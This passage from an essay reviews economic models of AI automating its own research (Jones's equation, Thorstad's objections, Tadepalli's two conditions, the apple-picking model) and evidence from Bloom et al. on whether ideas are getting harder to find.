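With an r of 2, each doubling takes about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so the total time stays below 3.5 years however many doublings there are. In the model, efficiency therefore goes to infinity at a finite date. This pattern is called hyperbolic growth, and the date is called a singularity. Ord isn't sure whether anyone in the field believes this will literally happen. The usual view is that such a curve may describe progress well for a while, until factors outside the model start to dominate.

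However, setting R equal to C × A leaves out human labour, so the table's last column applies only once AI can do all of AI research. An r above one therefore doesn't guarantee that AI will reach that point. Until it does, much of the growth in research effort has to come from people and compute. If both stop growing early enough, progress could come close to what the constant-effort column shows, whatever r would have been later.

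AI models that already help with research improve these prospects somewhat. Cunningham and colleagues include both human labour and AI's contribution. They separate the direct effect of past progress on further progress, which usually slows it, from the effect through more capable AI. Progress accelerates without new inputs if, with both effects combined, a 1% rise in efficiency speeds up further gains by more than 1%. They estimate that today's feedback is below this threshold but getting stronger.

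### Good's inference

Good's argument looks incomplete given this condition, because in Jones's model every machine can design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. If r is 0.5 and AI does all the research, the first three doublings might take one, two and four years. The machines would eventually leave people far behind, as Good said, but it would take centuries.

Other technologies also help to improve themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which power better tools for designing chips. Yet chip progress has still required more and more researchers. Good's conclusion also depends on r being above one and staying there long enough to matter.

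His argument also concerned intelligence, whereas A in these models is efficiency. Ord prefers to call the result a "labour explosion", because it multiplies the amount of work that AI researchers can do. He treats it as something like a lower bound, since those researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent when that was a better use of their time. That seems right if they're able to do it. But Ord acknowledges that a model of efficiency alone doesn't model an intelligence explosion, and the ability claim would apply to the step from one to the other.

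### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have assumed far more growth than they can justify. He criticises the hypothesis that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He points out that even if intelligence doubled every two years, it would take twenty years to rise a thousandfold. Most defenders expect much faster growth. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

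Thorstad argues that such claims need unusually strong evidence, and that rapid growth today isn't enough because rapid growth often levels off. A model from 1960 projected that the world's population would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

His second objection is the effort claim. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond without putting anything back. The first fish are near the surface and easy to fool. Later ones are deeper and harder to fool, so catches that once took minutes take days or weeks. He notes that many social scientists believe nearly all research eventually works this way.

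*Summary* (Harris 2024), a short account of Thorstad's paper, describes his remaining objections. One component of AI that is hard to improve could hold back all the others. Physical and financial limits could make further progress steadily more expensive. Finally, intelligence may improve much more slowly than the hardware behind it. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, a factor of about 33 million, and Thorstad doubts that computers became nearly that much more intelligent. In tasks such as chess, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

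Thorstad also thinks the arguments for an explosion are weak. Chalmers relied on a "proportionality thesis" that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. In support, he observed that Alan Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed the computer while most people design nothing of importance. Harris reports Thorstad's objection that one case can't show that the thesis holds at every level of intelligence, as the argument requires. Some of Turing's contemporaries were also probably more intelligent than he was but didn't design the first computer.

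Design effort had increased enormously while the capacity of computers doubled every 18 months, but Bostrom's argument treated that effort as roughly constant. In Jones's terms, constant effort producing constant growth would mean that β is zero, so ideas don't get harder to find. Any additional intelligence put into design would then speed up growth, and an explosion would follow almost automatically. Because effort had in fact increased, β is above zero, and an explosion depends on how far above zero it is.

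### Eth and Davidson's argument

In the comments under Harris's summary, the researcher Jaime Sevilla objects that growth can be hyperbolic even when ideas get much harder to find. Thorstad replies that he never claimed otherwise. He regards diminishing returns as one of several reasons for doubt, which a strong enough argument could overcome.

Eth and Davidson (2025), in Forethought's study of automated AI research, accept that researchers pick the easiest improvements first. They ask whether the feedback from better AI is stronger than this effect, which it is if r exceeds one. To estimate r, they compare how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. Under steady growth, r is the first rate divided by the second, so if software efficiency doubled every six months while effort doubled every year, r would be 2. They conclude that software has probably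 improved faster than effort has grown, although published estimates of r fall on both sides of one.

This is a good answer to the fishing pond argument, as long as AI can do all the research. The argument implies that β is above zero, which everyone in the dispute accepts, but an explosion requires only that β be smaller than λ. Evidence that research is getting harder therefore can't rule out an explosion unless it also shows how quickly research is getting harder.

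It's a weaker answer to Thorstad's demand for evidence that rapid growth will last. A value of r measured over the past decade describes only the ideas that researchers have already found. The equation gives no reason for β to stay the same, and Cunningham and colleagues expect the strength of the feedback to change as progress continues. In the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), rising difficulty can end a period of acceleration after it has begun. There is presumably also a limit to how good software can get, which Jones's equation leaves out. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, a follow-up to Eth and Davidson's work, includes the distance to software's effective limits in its calculation. That distance matters because an acceleration that lasts for three doublings would have very different consequences from one that lasts for thirty,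 even if r were the same at the start.

Thorstad's worry about bottlenecks also remains partly open. The basic equation has only one kind of effort, so it can't show what happens when one input is scarce. One commenter on Harris's summary argues that AI's inputs are less independent than Thorstad supposes. A developer short of data, for instance, can look for methods that need less. Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute limits how many experiments can run at once, but think there are plausible ways around this.

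The objection about hardware and intelligence affects Good's intelligence explosion more than theirs. Their model requires AI to do more research on the same chips, whether or not each AI researcher becomes more intelligent. But if Thorstad is right about how hardware relates to intelligence, a thousandfold rise in efficiency might bring a fairly modest rise in ability.

None of this is a reason to expect AI to stall below human level. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI's general intelligence may approach ours, and most of his paper concerns the growth that is supposed to follow. But his fishing pond argument applies equally well before then, when AI does only some of the research and people must supply the rest.

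### How long each round takes

Jones's equation treats the feedback as continuous, so an improvement speeds up research as soon as it is discovered. In practice, developers usually have to train a new model before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time, and he thinks economists' models have neglected it.

Suppose each generation of AI takes six months. In five years there will have been ten generations, and ten finite improvements can't add up to an infinite one, however large they are. So there is no singularity if the generation time is fixed, however fast the improvements grow. For a singularity, the generation time has to shrink rapidly towards zero.

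Ord also shows that growth can keep accelerating without reaching a singularity. For example, if dA/dt equals A × log(A), the growth rate rises forever, but efficiency is finite at every date. The standard equation can't produce this pattern because it raises A to a fixed power, which gives either a singularity or growth no faster than exponential.

Eth and Davidson expect training time to fall because better algorithms let developers run the same training on the same chips in less time. But they also note that developers can use efficiency gains to train larger and more capable models. Training runs then take as long as before. How much the generation time falls therefore depends partly on what developers choose, and a laboratory that wants the most capable model may have good reason to keep its training runs long.

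Ord's criticism applies to the extreme end of these models. It doesn't show that progress would be slow in ordinary terms, since ten large improvements in five years could still make AI far more capable.

### Feedback between fields of research

The models discussed so far cover only AI software improving itself. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy with several research sectors, in which progress in one makes researchers in the others more productive.

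A simplified case shows why this matters. Suppose AI does all the research on both AI software and computer chips, and r is 0.6 in each field. Neither field could sustain an acceleration on its own. But the amount of work AI can do depends on the efficiency of the software multiplied by the computing power of the chips. Each time cumulative research in both fields doubles, software efficiency doubles 0.6 times and computing power doubles 0.6 times. Together, they double the AI workforce 1.2 times, which is more than enough to keep the growth rate from falling, so progress accelerates. (This assumes that factories turn new designs into working chips immediately, which would make the real feedback slower.)

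Davidson and colleagues add economic feedback, in which better technology raises output and some of the extra output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if the technological and economic feedback together overcome diminishing returns. AI progress as a whole could therefore accelerate even if an estimate of r for software alone is below one.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds that when research groups share their improvements, the whole field can become self-amplifying even when no single group is. A laboratory that measured only its own progress might miss this.

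Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation, based on trends in AI progress, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reaches a singularity within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn this result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough.

That proviso matters a lot, because a bottleneck consists of tasks that AI can't do. The six years are also the time until a curve becomes infinite, so Ord's doubts about singularities apply here too. More importantly for the question of a stall, the simulation assumes that AI can already do all of software research. It may be a reasonable guide to what would happen after that, but people still have to get AI to that point, with whatever help AI can give them along the way.

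## Models in which weaker researchers cannot reach some ideas

Tadepalli objects to Jones's equation because it combines all research effort into a single total. If the equation described AI research correctly, he argues, enough first-year computer science students together would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

If Tadepalli is right to reject this, a developer can't always make up for a shortage of able researchers by spending more. Two models from 2026 allow for this possibility. In Cunningham and Shetty's model, weaker researchers cannot reach the harder ideas. Tadepalli divides research into tasks and assumes that AI can do only some of them.

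### Agents that find only the easier ideas

In the apple-picking model, Cunningham and Shetty arrange the possible improvements to an algorithm on a scale from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). People can find all of them. AI agents search faster for the same money, but they find only the improvements below their reach, H.

Each dollar finds a constant fraction of whatever the searcher could still find. Write P for spending on people and G for spending on agents, in units such that one unit spent on people leaves 37% of the improvements unfound. Agents search k times as fast per dollar. If the improvements are equally valuable and evenly spread, then

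share unfound = H × e^(−P − kG) + (1 − H) × e^(−P)

The first term covers the easier improvements, which both people and agents can find, and the second covers the harder ones, which only people can find.

Suppose there are 100 improvements, H is 0.4 and agents search five times as fast per dollar. Agents can find only 40 of the improvements, but the first dollar spent on them finds improvements at twice the rate of a dollar spent on people (5 × 40 against 100). This advantage shrinks as agents use up their 40. Once they have found 25, they can find only 15 more, while people could find any of the remaining 75. A dollar is then equally productive spent on either, because 5 × 15 is 75. So it is best to use agents until 75% of the improvements remain, and then switch to people. Agents working alone would always leave at least 60% unfound.

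Cheaper agents barely change this. If agents cost a tenth as much, they would be worth using until 61% of the improvements remained, but 60% would be out of their reach at any price. If their reach rose from 0.4 to 0.6 at the original price, they would be worth using until only 50% remained. In this model, a moderate gain in ability is therefore worth more than being able to run ten times as many agents for the same money.

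The agents also save little money. If people alone would spend $100 million to find 90% of the improvements, a team using agents would spend about $96 million, including $8.5 million on the agents. The savings are small because people still have to look for the harder improvements, and they find many of the easier ones along the way. This result depends on the assumption that people can't direct their search. If they could leave the easy improvements to agents, the savings would be larger. Cunningham and Shetty accept that real researchers do direct their attention, but they aren't sure how much this would change their conclusions.

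### One jump for each generation of models

The agents leave fewer improvements to make, but after the switch, each dollar spent on people still removes the same fraction of what remains as it would have without agents.

If the developer then releases a new model with a reach of 0.5, agents become worth using again until the unfound share has fallen by another sixth, after which people take over at their old rate. Each generation of models therefore brings a one-time jump in progress. In the growth models that Cunningham and Shetty contrast with their own, a better AI permanently speeds up research, either by making people more productive or by adding to the number of researchers.

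The mathematician Terence Tao has noticed a similar pattern with the Erdős problems, a large collection of open mathematical questions. AI has been good at solving the easiest ones, and he suggests that it may solve a few more after the next big advance in the models.

Cunningham and Shetty don't expect AI progress to look jumpy from the outside, because developers release models often and AI also helps people with their own work. The model also leaves out the fact that a person's discovery can create new improvements for agents to find. That omission could matter a lot, because if every deep idea comes with a hundred easy refinements, agents will have plenty to do as long as people keep having deep ideas.

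Cunningham and Shetty also translate their model into Jones's terms. The returns to research effort, r, stay constant when people do the research, but fall towards zero when agents do it, as the agents use up the improvements within their reach. Estimates of r come largely from periods when people did nearly all the research, so they may be far too high for agents that can't find everything people can. In that case, a measured r of 2 would not guarantee that AI could sustain its own progress.

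Cunningham and colleagues get temporary accelerations, which they call "growth spurts", from a different assumption, that AI helps to improve only some of the algorithms a developer uses. Suppose a training run spends 50 hours on each of two processes and AI keeps halving the time for the second. The run shrinks from 100 hours to 75 and then to 62.5, but it can never take less than 50. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and less with designing new architectures (the basic structures of models).

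Cunningham and Shetty think pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, is also hard for agents to improve, because finding out whether a change works at full scale is expensive. Their model fits tests in which agents improve quickly and then level off, but those tests don't show whether the next generation of agents will level off much higher.

### When more searching can replace better searching

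Whether more researchers can make up for less able ones depends partly on what they are searching through. Cunningham's draft essay *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds* distinguishes three cases. In the first, nothing about one option helps to predict another. Biologists looking for new species are roughly in this case, and intelligence barely helps them beyond keeping track of where they have looked. In the second, similar options have similar results, so a simple rule of thumb is enough to choose the next test. In the third, the options share a deep structure, as in protein folding, and someone who understands it can predict which options are good without testing them all.

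Ability therefore matters most in the third case. If AI research resembled the hunt for new species, anyone who had the resources to run the tests could find any idea. The ability claim holds only if finding some ideas requires understanding something that weaker researchers can't.

Even in these models, a weak researcher might find the right idea by trying every possibility. Suppose an idea requires ten yes-or-no choices, and a test shows only whether all ten are right. There are about a thousand combinations, so a laboratory could try them all. With a hundred choices there are about 10^30 combinations, and running ten times as many tests would let the laboratory cover only about three more choices. Brute force can therefore extend a researcher's reach a little, but the number of tests required soon becomes impractical.

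AI research probably includes both kinds of problem. Adjusting the settings of a known method is close to blind search, while inventing a new method seems to need more understanding. It is unclear how much more a stronger researcher contributes than a weaker one. Cunningham and colleagues say that the field has a poor understanding of "the returns to intelligence", and of how people and AI systems differ.

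### How AI could stall below human level

In the apple-picking model so far, people can eventually find everything, so research never has to stop. The following original example uses invented numbers to show what could happen if people's reach is limited too.

Ideas are spread evenly from 0 (the easiest) to 1 (the hardest), and people can find those up to 0.6. Before each new model, people and the existing AI find every idea that either of them can reach. The new model's reach is then

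next reach = 0.2 + b × share of ideas found

The 0.2 is the reach developers get from chips and data without any new ideas. The number b, which is unrelated to Jones's β, measures how much discoveries add to the next model's reach. By the time the first model arrives, people have already found their 60%.

| b | Reach of the first three models | Where AI stops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, below people |
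| 0.7 | 0.62, 0.63, 0.64 | about 0.67, just above people |
| 0.9 | 0.74, 0.87, 0.98 | it doesn't stop until it has found every idea |

With b at 0.5, the first model can't find anything that people haven't already found, so the share of ideas found doesn't grow and the next model is no better. Progress stalls below human level even though 40% of the ideas remain. Hiring more people or running more copies of the model wouldn't help, because they would all search the same exhausted 60%.

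With b at 0.7, the first model slightly surpasses people and finds a few ideas that they couldn't. Those ideas improve the next model, but each improvement is smaller than the last. With b at 0.9, each model finds enough ideas to make the next one much better, until there are none left to find. AI passes people if b is above two thirds, and eventually finds every idea if b is at least 0.8. So a fairly small difference in b can determine whether AI stalls below human level or far surpasses people.

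A developer could estimate b roughly by training two models on the same data with the same amount of compute, one with today's methods and one with methods from five years ago. Both would attempt increasingly difficult research problems with no time limit. If the newer model solved problems that the older one never could, the discoveries of those five years would have made new ideas reachable for AI, so b would be well above zero. If it solved only the same problems but used a tenth of the compute, b would be close to zero despite the gain in efficiency. b can't be measured exactly, because nobody knows what share of all possible ideas researchers have found.

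More compute could end the stall if developers used it to train a stronger model. In the first row of the table, raising the 0.2 to 0.35 would give the next model a reach of 0.65, and later models would improve until they stopped at 0.7.

The illustration also assumes that people and AI find the same ideas hard. AI that is weaker than people overall may still find some ideas that they can't. With b at 0.5, though, the next model would surpass people only if the total share of ideas found rose above 80%, so AI would have to find more than half of the ideas that people had missed. If b were just below two thirds, one or two unexpected discoveries might be enough. People's reach can also grow through better training or tools, and a defender of the ability claim would have to show that this growth stops too soon.

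Cunningham and Shetty describe their own dynamic model as a proof of concept. People's reach stays at 1, and only a superhuman agent could find the harder ideas above 1. In each period, agents find everything within their reach, and people find a fixed fraction of what remains below 1. Agents are useless until the total number of ideas found passes a minimum. After that, the reach of the next generation of agents rises in proportion to how far the total exceeds the minimum.

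In this model too, AI progress can stall below human level. Suppose the ideas are evenly spread, the ideas within people's reach count as 1, and the minimum is 0.2. The next generation's reach is then b × (ideas found − 0.2). Once people have found everything they can, the agents' reach is 0.8 × b. If b is 1.2, they stop at 0.96, just short of people. If b is 1.3, they get to 1.04 and begin finding ideas that people can't, and each generation then improves by more than the last.

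In the second row of the table, AI passed people and then stopped. That can't happen here if ideas are evenly spread, because they would have to become scarcer above people's reach. Under Cunningham and Shetty's condition, agents keep improving without people when b multiplied by the density of ideas around the agents' current reach exceeds one. Nobody has measured that density, and progress so far can't show how many ideas lie beyond anything people or AI have found.

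### Tadepalli's two conditions

Cunningham and Shetty assume that agents are plentiful. Tadepalli assumes instead that a laboratory has a fixed number of chips for running AI researchers and a fixed number of people. In this model, AI can do some research tasks, and only people can do the rest.

Extra work on one task only partly makes up for a lack of work on another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. At zero, neither can replace the other, and at any value below one, the scarcer kind becomes a bottleneck. Tadepalli uses 0.61, a figure from an Epoch AI model of how AI affects the economy.

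In his model, AI can improve in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do, and in efficiency, which is the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute. A self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve quickly.

Efficiency alone isn't enough because the tasks that only people can do hold back the rest. However cheap AI labour becomes, research output can't exceed

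number of people / (1 − share of tasks AI can do)^(1/(1 − elasticity))

where output is in units of one researcher's work. If AI can do half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, and unlimited AI labour multiplies output by at most about six. If AI can do 75% of the tasks, the limit is about 35 times, and at 90% it is about 370 times. With an elasticity of zero, the same limits would be only 2, 4 and 10.

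Greater capability alone isn't enough to keep progress from slowing either. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, and its chips can run AI that does as much work as another 100. If the AI learned to do every research task, the laboratory would still have the equivalent of 1,100 researchers, because wider capability spreads the same AI labour over more tasks. When total research labour is nearly constant, progress slows as ideas get harder to find.

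Tadepalli expresses both conditions as returns to research effort. Efficiency returns are the r from the last section, applied to the compute for running AI researchers. Capability returns are the number of times the limit on output doubles each time cumulative research doubles. Progress accelerates if both numbers are above one, and the smaller eventually determines how fast.

In this model, the share of AI research tasks that only people can do keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Eth and Davidson's argument starts from AI that can do every task, so Tadepalli has shown that an acceleration could begin before AI reaches that point, if the human share shrinks fast enough.

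Tadepalli's answer to the problem of Radford and the students is less complete. He still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task that AI can do, so in his model, once AI can choose research directions at all, enough poor choosers are as good as one excellent one. He acknowledges this, and considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That may be true of writing test code, but his original objection seems strongest for tasks like choosing a research direction.

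People can also do every task in his model, and no task ever becomes impossible. If either condition fails, progress slows but never stops. The model is therefore about the effort claim and the share of research that AI can take over, and it can't produce the stall in the first row of the table above.

### How close AI is to meeting the conditions

Tadepalli estimates efficiency returns with Eth and Davidson's method. He puts efficiency growth at 0.92 log points a year, so the same chips do about 2.5 times as much work each year. Dividing this by 0.86, his figure for staff growth, gives efficiency returns of 1.07. This means that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the doubling needed to sustain the next round.

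The 0.92 is a weighted average of four published estimates, which range from 0.09 to 1.17. Efficiency returns would be about 0.1 with the lowest estimate and about 1.4 with the highest. The theory requires a measure of the compute needed to run models. Only the highest estimate measures this, and it was inferred from the prices of a small number of openly available models over a short period. The other three concern the compute needed for training.

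To estimate capability returns, he uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that an AI model completes with 50% success. Time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributes 46% of that growth to better software and the rest to extra training compute, and he counts only the software share. He then uses METR's tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These figures give capability returns of 3.45.

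Because all of these inputs are uncertain, he also drew 200,000 sets of them at random from plausible ranges.

| | Central estimate | Range containing 95% of draws | Draws above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli says the 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration. He chose the ranges to cover the published evidence, which is noisy and mostly describes the past. The central estimate for capability is also near the optimistic end of what the evidence allows for some inputs, and the median draw is only 2.01.

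He is more confident that the efficiency condition is the harder one to meet. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80% of the draws. In 37% of the draws, capability was improving fast enough and efficiency wasn't, while the reverse happened in only 7%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, more than learning all the other inputs together.

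So in this model, if AI fails to accelerate its own progress, the reason is more likely to be that AI labour doesn't get cheaper fast enough than that there are too many tasks AI still can't do. The comparison leaves out the compute for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. It also depends on using task length as a measure of difficulty.

### Whether longer tasks are harder tasks

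Tadepalli has no list of the research tasks that AI can do, so he assumes that a model with a time horizon of ten hours can do every task that takes a skilled person less than ten hours, and none that takes longer.

There is some reason to expect this to be roughly right. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes a mechanism in which a task consists of many independent steps and fails if any step fails. AI that gets 1% of steps wrong will complete a 69-step task about half the time. If it gets only 0.1% wrong, it will complete a task of about 690 steps equally often. The longer task has no harder steps than the shorter one, and AI completes it by making fewer mistakes, so this mechanism doesn't involve ideas being out of reach.

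Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to test how the time a task takes humans relates to its difficulty for AI. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models completed it, and their only assumption about how difficulty relates to human time was that longer tasks are at least as hard. Length predicted difficulty well overall, but between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

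This may make Tadepalli's estimate of capability growth too high. They put GPT-4's time horizon at about 4 minutes, so leading models crossed the easy stretch in the period since 2023, which he uses for his growth rate.

Task length is a weaker guide to what AI finds hard in other kinds of work. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests agents on everyday computer tasks. Of the tasks that take people more than two hours, 76.3% were hard for agents, but so were 44.4% of those that take less than half an hour, partly because the agents had trouble with what was on the screen. In a METR note (2026), a main author of its time-horizon study reports that time horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer tasks than for software. In one set of paid programming jobs, a job's price, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, didn't predict whether AI could do it.

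*InteractiveWorld* (2026) compares tasks of the same type, using eight models and 120 tasks in six families. Success rates fell as tasks got longer in 45 of the 48 combinations of model and family, but the paper warns that this doesn't prove that length causes the failures.

AI research seems to contain tasks that are hard for AI for reasons other than length. Nine developers of the model described in *ZGCM-1* (2026) rated how independently AI could do 11 kinds of research work. Their team's consensus put running experiments at the fourth of five levels, where AI plans and carries out the work within goals that people set. It put designing architectures and learning algorithms at only the second, where AI follows procedures that people specify. In the project described in *Atria Dawn* (2026), agents proposed the option in 55.4% of decisions about methods and settings but in only 16.9% of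 decisions about goals or scope. Choosing a goal may not take long, but the choice can determine whether months of work are worth anything. Both sets of figures are developers' accounts of their own projects, so the pattern is worth testing but has not been reliably measured.

Capability returns of 3.45 leave some room for error. Tadepalli's formula would give about 2.3 with METR's longer-run figure, a doubling of the time horizon every 196 days since 2019. His estimate of how much research work consists of long tasks is less certain, because it rests on only 15 tasks of more than four hours, none measured at more than 18.5 hours. When he includes all tasks longer than an hour, each doubling automates only about 30% of the remaining human work, and capability returns fall to about 1.4. Both changes together lower them to about 0.9, which is too low for a self-sustaining acceleration. His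 conclusion that efficiency is the likelier limit therefore holds under either change alone, but may not hold under both.

*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) presents a more pessimistic model, in which people have to help with some fraction of the decisions in every task because the agent's existing knowledge doesn't cover them. Better agents need less help, but a task twice as big still takes about twice as much human effort. If the fraction stays the same as AI improves, a longer time horizon doesn't steadily eliminate human work, and capability eventually limits progress. If the fraction keeps shrinking, Tadepalli's picture is more accurate. METR's note gives some support to the pessimistic view by warning that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. An AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take a person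 longer to fix.

For the ability claim, measuring difficulty in hours has a further problem. METR bases a task's length only on the times of people who completed it. If one of four skilled people finishes in two hours and the other three give up, METR records a two-hour task. It has reasonable grounds for leaving out the failures, because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. But an idea that only one researcher in a thousand can find might take that researcher an afternoon, and an AI with a time horizon of several months might still never find it.

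## Research productivity in industry and science

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results in computer chips, crops, medicine, individual companies and the whole US economy. It found that in nearly every case, research effort had risen enormously while progress had stayed steady or slowed, so research productivity had fallen. Charles Jones, who co-wrote the paper, also devised the growth equation that others now apply to AI.

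According to Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, the paper by Bloom and his co-authors ostensibly tests a prediction of some growth models that a fixed number of researchers can keep improving a technology by the same percentage every year. The paper therefore measures progress in percentages wherever possible, and much of the later dispute has been about that choice.

### What the measurements cover

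To measure research effort, Bloom and his co-authors usually divided spending on research and development (R&D) by the average earnings of men with a university degree. If those earnings average $100,000, a company that spends $10 million on R&D counts as having 100 researchers, even if half the money went on equipment. The well-known claim that chips need 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s is therefore based on spending rather than a count of people in laboratories.

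The table below gives their main results, mostly from the working paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017).

| | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Years for productivity to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s to 2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold | 13 |
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 10 |
| Corn, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7 |
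| Wheat, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 11 |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold | 20 |
| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | 10 |
| Companies, by sales growth | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 6 |

Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, but the research behind them grew much faster. The estimated fall in research productivity depends heavily on which research counts. Including research on pesticides and other crop protection reduces the fall for corn from 52-fold to 12-fold, and for cotton it turns the fall into a rise of about two thirds.

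Research effort on diseases is measured by the number of published papers or clinical trials. In 1985, each published cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, and by 2006 to just over one. But productivity had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so ideas in a field may get easier to find before they get harder. Publication counts are also a poor measure of effort. If scientists began splitting the same work into two papers, measured productivity would halve.

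Of the 469 publicly listed US firms that Bloom and his co-authors could follow for three decades, about 12% had rising research productivity. The company figures are probably their weakest evidence that ideas are getting harder to find, because successful companies usually grow more slowly as they mature, regardless of how productive their research is.

### Steady progress in chips

The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years since 1971, a pattern known as Moore's law. That makes between 21 and 22 doublings in the 43 years to 2014. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, which is only about four doublings, or one every ten years. If doubling the density of chips in two years took 1,000 researchers in 1971, it took 18,000 in 2014, so the steady growth in chip density hid a fall in research productivity.

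If the chip industry had kept its research effort at the 1971 level, Jones's equation implies that progress would have slowed severely but not stalled. With the rate of diminishing returns that Bloom and colleagues calculate for chips, the equation implies that chips would have improved about a thousandfold by 2014, instead of about three-million-fold. Chips in 2014 would have been about as good as actual chips were in 1991, and the next doubling would have taken more than eight years.

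Chips had the mildest diminishing returns of any case for which Bloom and his co-authors calculated them, though people often cite chips as the leading example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip density doubled about five times for each doubling of research effort, so the returns to research effort, r, were about 5. For the whole US economy, their figures imply an r of only about 0.3. Research productivity in chips fell fast because research effort grew fast. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept paying for more research even as each researcher achieved less.

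*Draft for comment*, a post on the Progress Forum, argues that many readers from outside economics have misunderstood Bloom et al.'s paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, and that progress need not stagnate as ideas get harder to find. However, steady progress has depended on rising research spending. The paper estimates that the US has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep its economy growing at the same rate.

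The estimate for chips also depends on which companies and which research to include. Counting only the research most relevant to chips gives an 8-fold rise in effort, while counting more broadly gives a 26-fold rise. For Intel alone, research productivity fell 347-fold. One possible explanation, raised on the blog Nintil, is that some companies got worse at research. That may be part of the reason, but Intel accounted for just 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971, so its effort was bound to grow much faster than the industry's. The 18-fold estimate avoids this problem by including dozens of firms.

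### Whether percentages are the right yardstick

*Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, by Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), is the most detailed criticism of the paper. Their first objection is that the results depend on what counts as one idea. Research productivity fell 18-fold if each idea improves a chip by a fixed percentage, but it rose about 64,000-fold if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, because chips were gaining over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. We can't tell from the chip data which kind of idea researchers were having. A commentary in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* similarly questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

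Guzey and his co-authors also say the paper measures progress inconsistently. It counts medical progress in years of life gained, because life expectancy has risen by about the same number of years each decade. Crop yields have also risen in a straight line, but the paper measures them in percentages. Measuring both the same way would make the fall in research productivity either smaller for crops or larger for medicine.

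In their reply, Bloom and his co-authors accept that ideas have no natural unit. They say their claim is about exponential growth, which has raised living standards for more than a century. If research must grow exponentially to make crop yields rise linearly, sustaining exponential growth must be even harder.

The reply successfully defends their claim about growth, but the title and the press coverage suggest something broader. Their figures don't show that a typical researcher now has good ideas less often than in 1971, because researchers may have just as many, each making a smaller percentage difference.

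The choice of unit matters less than it seems for whether AI could stall, because reaching a given target takes the same work whether people describe the distance as ten doublings or a thousandfold improvement. The unit can still affect forecasts. Someone who expects each idea to add a fixed amount will predict a very different amount of work from someone who expects each to add a fixed percentage, and only knowledge of the field can show which expectation is more realistic.

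### Measuring innovation in a whole economy

Even if a single field runs short of ideas, research as a whole may not, because new fields open up. A study of progress in vacuum tubes would not have predicted transistors. For this reason, Bloom and his co-authors also examined the whole US economy, where the benefits of new fields should appear.

Their measure for the economy is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amount of labour and capital doesn't explain. Guzey and colleagues think it is a terrible measure of innovation. US total factor productivity fell by about 2% between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000, crop yields rose by 16% and life expectancy rose by 2.6 years. Italy's was lower in 2019 than in 1970, although real income per person had doubled and nobody thinks Italian technology had got worse. The measure also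 misses most of the value of free services such as Wikipedia.

These examples show that total factor productivity is unreliable, especially over a decade or for one country. The estimated 41-fold fall in research productivity may well be much too large. But a factor of 23 comes from the rise in research effort, and less than a factor of two from slower growth. If research productivity had stayed constant since the 1930s, innovation would now have to be 23 times as fast as it was then, with nearly all the difference missing from the statistics. The statistics may miss a lot, but probably not that much.

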